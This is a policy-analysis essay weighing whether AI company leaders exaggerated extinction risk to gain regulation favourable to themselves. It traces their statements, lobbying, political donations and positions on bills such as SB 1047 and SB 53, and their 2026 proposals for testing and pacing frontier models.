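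Altman's views in 2015 don't prove what he believed in 2023. Six days before the statement came out, he told his London audience that he was an optimist. That November, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, he told an interviewer that he did not think everyone would go extinct. He did not contradict himself, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to work on preventing it. But his emphasis varied a good deal with the occasion.

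The earlier evidence for Hassabis is weaker. In a TIME profile in January 2023, months before the statement, he urged caution with powerful AI and defended DeepMind's delay in releasing a chatbot called Sparrow. ChatGPT was already on the market, so a sceptic could say he was presenting DeepMind's lateness as caution.

Most chief executives of large technology companies did not join in the talk of extinction, though they should have been eager to if it were good business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Both ran much larger incumbents than OpenAI or Anthropic. Zuckerberg's view is weaker evidence because Meta later bet on open-weight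 models and had the most to lose from rules against them. Nadella's is stronger because he played the danger down even though Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and would have shared in any protection gained through fear of AI.

The statement and the arguments around it bear on whether the leaders made the risk sound greater than they believed it was. Altman's 2015 posts are the best evidence that he did not invent his fear.

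### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's reply

LeCun made the accusation most directly on 29 October, three days before the Bletchley summit. In a post on X that Futurism quotes, he wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "doing massive corporate lobbying" and "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He added that Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

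LeCun expected people to get more and more of their information through AI systems. If regulation wiped out open-weight models, he argued, a few companies on the US West Coast and in China would own those systems and so control "people's entire digital diet", as DailyAI quotes him. He thought this would endanger democracy and cultural diversity, and he considered the doomsday scenarios preposterous. He accepted rules for products but objected to rules for research and development.

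Meta, LeCun's employer, had an obvious interest in this argument. It had released Llama 2 that July, and The Decoder's *What is the real risk of AI moving forward* suggests that it may have wanted its models to become a common base for other companies' products, as Google's Android did for smartphones. The same article argues that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer and was probably stating his own beliefs. That is a fair defence, but anyone who accepts it should also consider it for Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

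Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge that week. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him saying that some large technology companies, which he did not name, "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of extinction. He worried that this fear would lead to licensing, which he thought could crush innovation.

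Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's account. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies "inadvertently". This made his charge harder to refute because it did not depend on whether the scientists were sincere. It also moved the argument from whether the danger was real to who would benefit from the rules.

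LeCun had a case on that point, but he overstated it. Neither Altman nor Amodei had asked the Senate to ban open-weight models, and lobbying documents published by TIME in June showed that OpenAI had asked for lighter rules. Still, Amodei's proposed tests could have kept a powerful open-weight model off the market.

Hassabis replied in a CNBC interview on 31 October. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim* reports that he denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He named three kinds of risk. The near-term harms were misinformation, deepfakes and bias. Bad actors could also use general-purpose AI for harm, which he called a question of "proliferation" and of who has access. In the longer term, developers might fail to control artificial general intelligence or give it the right goals. He did not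 want to wait until "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening" to start work on rules.

Hassabis had a good answer to the complaint that the leaders were using extinction to justify regulation, because two of his three risks do not depend on extinction. His answer also explained why he wanted to begin before the worst dangers were present. But it did not address LeCun's main objection. Open release is the most obvious way for bad actors to get access to powerful models, and Hassabis did not say whether he would restrict it, at what level of capability, or how he would keep a few companies from controlling what remained. Denying bad motives also could not settle how the rules would affect competitors.

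The exchange is therefore mostly relevant to the claim that the leaders' rules would burden their rivals more than themselves, which Hassabis did not settle. He was more explicit in July 2026, when he proposed testing all frontier models, "whether they are open or closed", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

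## What did the leaders say and do once binding laws were proposed?

The first serious test of what the leaders had asked for in 2023 was SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The bill did not require a licence. It spared small developers, as Altman had told the US Senate a law should.

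### SB 1047

OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it had been proposed. Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with 2023, when Altman had asked Congress, not a state, for regulation. But Congress was not close to passing anything similar, so in practice OpenAI was arguing for no binding rule.

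Anthropic offered its support only if Wiener amended the bill. In a July 2024 letter, it objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred and to a new state agency for frontier models. It wanted companies to design their own safety plans and to be liable if a catastrophe followed. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain.

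The amendments made the bill lighter for every developer it covered, which suggests the aim was not to burden rivals. But they fit badly with the mandatory tests Amodei had asked the Senate for a year earlier, because a test that a model must pass before release is a form of enforcement before harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. He says laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic settled on asking for transparency. That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in July 2023, when he asked for the tests.

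Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which made it hard to describe as a barrier to start-ups. Newsom gave that limit as one of his reasons for the veto, arguing that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

### Altman's answer about prior approval

Altman returned to the US Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. The official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, shows that the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, began by celebrating the end of SB 1047. Cruz said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of the California legislature had passed it. He then asked how harmful it would be, in the race for AI, to follow the EU and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

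Cruz's question was loaded. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, pointed out that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and the EU does not require developers of general-purpose models to get permission before releasing them. Altman might have defended a narrower scheme if Cruz had asked about one. But a licence for powerful models is a form of prior approval, and in 2023 Altman had put a licensing agency first among the rules he wanted. He did not try to distinguish that proposal from the approval Cruz asked about.

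His other answers were milder. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid it could go too far "as I have learned more about how the world works". He told Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that standards from NIST could be helpful but that he did not think the industry needed them. The other three witnesses, from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all said the industry did need them. Altman worried about standards "being set too early" and wanted the industry to work them out before a government body adopted them.

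In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who put Altman's 2023 and 2025 positions side by side and asked what had changed. Both OpenAI's needs and the politics had changed. Altman spent much of the 2025 hearing asking for permits, electricity and legal certainty for a $500 billion programme of data centres. He had agreed in 2023 with a senator who proposed a licensing agency, and in 2025 he agreed with one who despised the idea, so it is hard to treat either answer as a settled conviction. The 2025 answer is also evidence against a sustained plan to win protection through licensing, because a company with such a plan would be unlikely to tell Congress that prior approval would be a disaster.

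### Preemption and SB 53

In its March 2025 submission to the White House on a national AI plan, OpenAI proposed preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In return, companies would voluntarily share models with the federal government for testing. The proposal would have lightened the rules for both start-ups and large companies. Google also supported preemption of state laws on frontier models in its submission.

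In the same submission, OpenAI described its competitor DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, as state-controlled and suggested restrictions on models produced in China. The restrictions would have helped OpenAI, but it justified them by citing Chinese state power, privacy and security, not the risk of extinction.

A budget bill that passed the House in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard to replace them. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article on 5 June, calling it too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast, and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

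California then passed a transparency law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its most extensive requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. Chamber of Progress, a trade group partly funded by Google, criticised the bill.

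Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, because it already published much of what the law required. Its support resembles the strategy that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. But the competitors SB 53 covered were mainly OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass transparency bills in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315).

### Whose money, and for what

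Both individuals and companies gave political money, and the donations supported opposing goals. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in 2025 that Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest, Leading the Future, opposes strict state AI laws. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna used their own money, not OpenAI's, to give it $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

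In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million of corporate money to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. According to Gizmodo, it had also spent $910,000 on lobbying during part of 2025. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies moving into political spending.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Brockman was therefore funding opposition to a legislator whose bill Anthropic supported. OpenAI's president and Anthropic were financing opposite sides of the fight over state laws, which would be odd if the lab leaders had a common strategy for getting rules against smaller rivals.

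### Sacks and LeCun renew the charge

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, that SB 53 exempted companies below the revenue limit, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

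The reply answers the complaint about start-ups well, at least for SB 53. It does less to show that Anthropic was not exaggerating the danger, since no exemption could show that. Sacks was not neutral either, because he was a venture capitalist and an official who wanted fewer state laws.

LeCun renewed his criticism in November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to carry out a large cyberattack with little human involvement. The Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes LeCun's view that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to spread fear and shut out open-weight competitors. But the hackers had misused a closed model, so the incident did little to show that closed models are safer. SB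 53, which Anthropic had just supported, also did not stop anyone from publishing an open-weight model. A company can still benefit from a senator's alarm, whatever the facts of the incident.

Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had argued for regulation even when this drew accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

### Three proposals in the summer of 2026

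In his June 2026 essay, Amodei returned to mandatory testing. He wrote that the model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI posed "very real risks to cybersecurity", so transparency was no longer enough. Hassabis and Altman published their own plans within about five weeks. Each of the three modeled his plan on an existing institution. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Hassabis chose FINRA, a broker-funded body that supervises American brokers under federal oversight, and Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The table draws on Amodei's essay and on the comparison in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

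| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would regulate | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | An industry-funded standards body under federal oversight | A US-led international forum |
| Is testing mandatory? | Yes | Voluntary at first, perhaps mandatory later | The forum would certify companies and countries, using access to models and markets as leverage |
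| Who could block a release | The government, from the start | The body, if passing its reviews became a condition of selling a model | The forum could restrict access, but has no direct veto in Axios' account |
| Who is exempt | Models below a compute threshold | Models behind the frontier | Models behind the frontier |

Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the power to block models to apply only to those four risks, with protection against political favouritism. Hassabis's plan gives the industry the most influence over its own regulator, since the companies would fund the regulator. Axios notes that the three labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

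So far, though, the government had used its influence against the leaders themselves. Axios reports that Washington intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had left his White House post, warned that such restrictions could undercut Trump's AI strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Altman was more accommodating. In September he called the government's review of OpenAI's next model, Astra, a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His tone had softened since he used the word "disastrous", but this review was voluntary, whereas a licence would be mandatory.

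### Pacing the frontier

Amodei went further that month and asked the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The political scientist Dave Karpf objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry should not police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown can preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when it begins.

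On 30 November the three leaders all spoke out again within hours. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but set out five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would have to examine frontier models.
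- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside the labs with roughly the access of an employee.
- **A speed limit.** A much stronger model could not help to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** The government could block a company from training or releasing a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities.

Two more of Amodei's positions bear on the charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from liability for harm. Large companies that accept regulation often ask for one national rule and a legal shield in return, but Amodei rejected a single national rule in most areas and rejected the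 legal shield entirely.

Altman and Brockman's proposal was shorter and left more open. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the labs would agree on these limits and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is harsh but understandable, since limits that "evolve" can always move. Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, endorsed a global initiative that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for.

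VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe the day's statements as a plea from all three labs for strict limits. The charge of regulatory capture fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that rich companies can afford more easily, and a power to block models with weak safeguards could stop an open-weight developer who reached a dangerous capability a year after Anthropic did. By contrast, the waiting period would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, giving the others time to catch up.

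### Was the training delay a costly act?

Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Amodei saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay. He said the delay had let staff move to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

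Anthropic appears to have given up some of its lead for its beliefs by giving its rivals six weeks, but how much is less clear. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

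That estimate measures the benefit to the world, but the capture debate depends on how much Anthropic loses. The two are connected, because if research goes on and the next model is only slightly less capable than it would otherwise have been at that date, Anthropic loses little ground to OpenAI or Google. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic had listed on the stock market earlier in November, and its shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news may have moved them.

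The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it. In Lifland's model, using it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for everyone would delay it by about two months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days when Amodei recommended at least 60 could be a sign of insincerity, but a sincere company might do the same if it feared falling behind competitors who did not wait at all. Because the wait required little sacrifice, it is only weak evidence that Amodei believes his warnings.

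### Which requests are law?

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the leaders' main proposals for frontier models, though states had enacted the lightest of them, transparency requirements.

| Date | Speaker | Request | Position on an actual bill | Law in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman | Federal licences above a threshold | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 | No |
| July 2023 | Amodei | Tests a model must pass before release | Anthropic had SB 1047 softened, then gave it qualified support | No |
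| March 2025 | OpenAI | Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI asked California to accept federal or EU commitments in place of SB 53's duties | No |
| June 2025 | Amodei | Transparency rules | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 | In some states, including California |
| July 2026 | Hassabis | A standards body to test frontier models | Google had opposed SB 1047 | No |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Mandatory testing, waiting periods and a power to block models | Anthropic had backed state transparency bills, which contain none of these | No |

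The European Commission has the clearest legal power to keep a frontier model off the market. That power comes from the AI Act, which OpenAI lobbied to soften when it was a draft.
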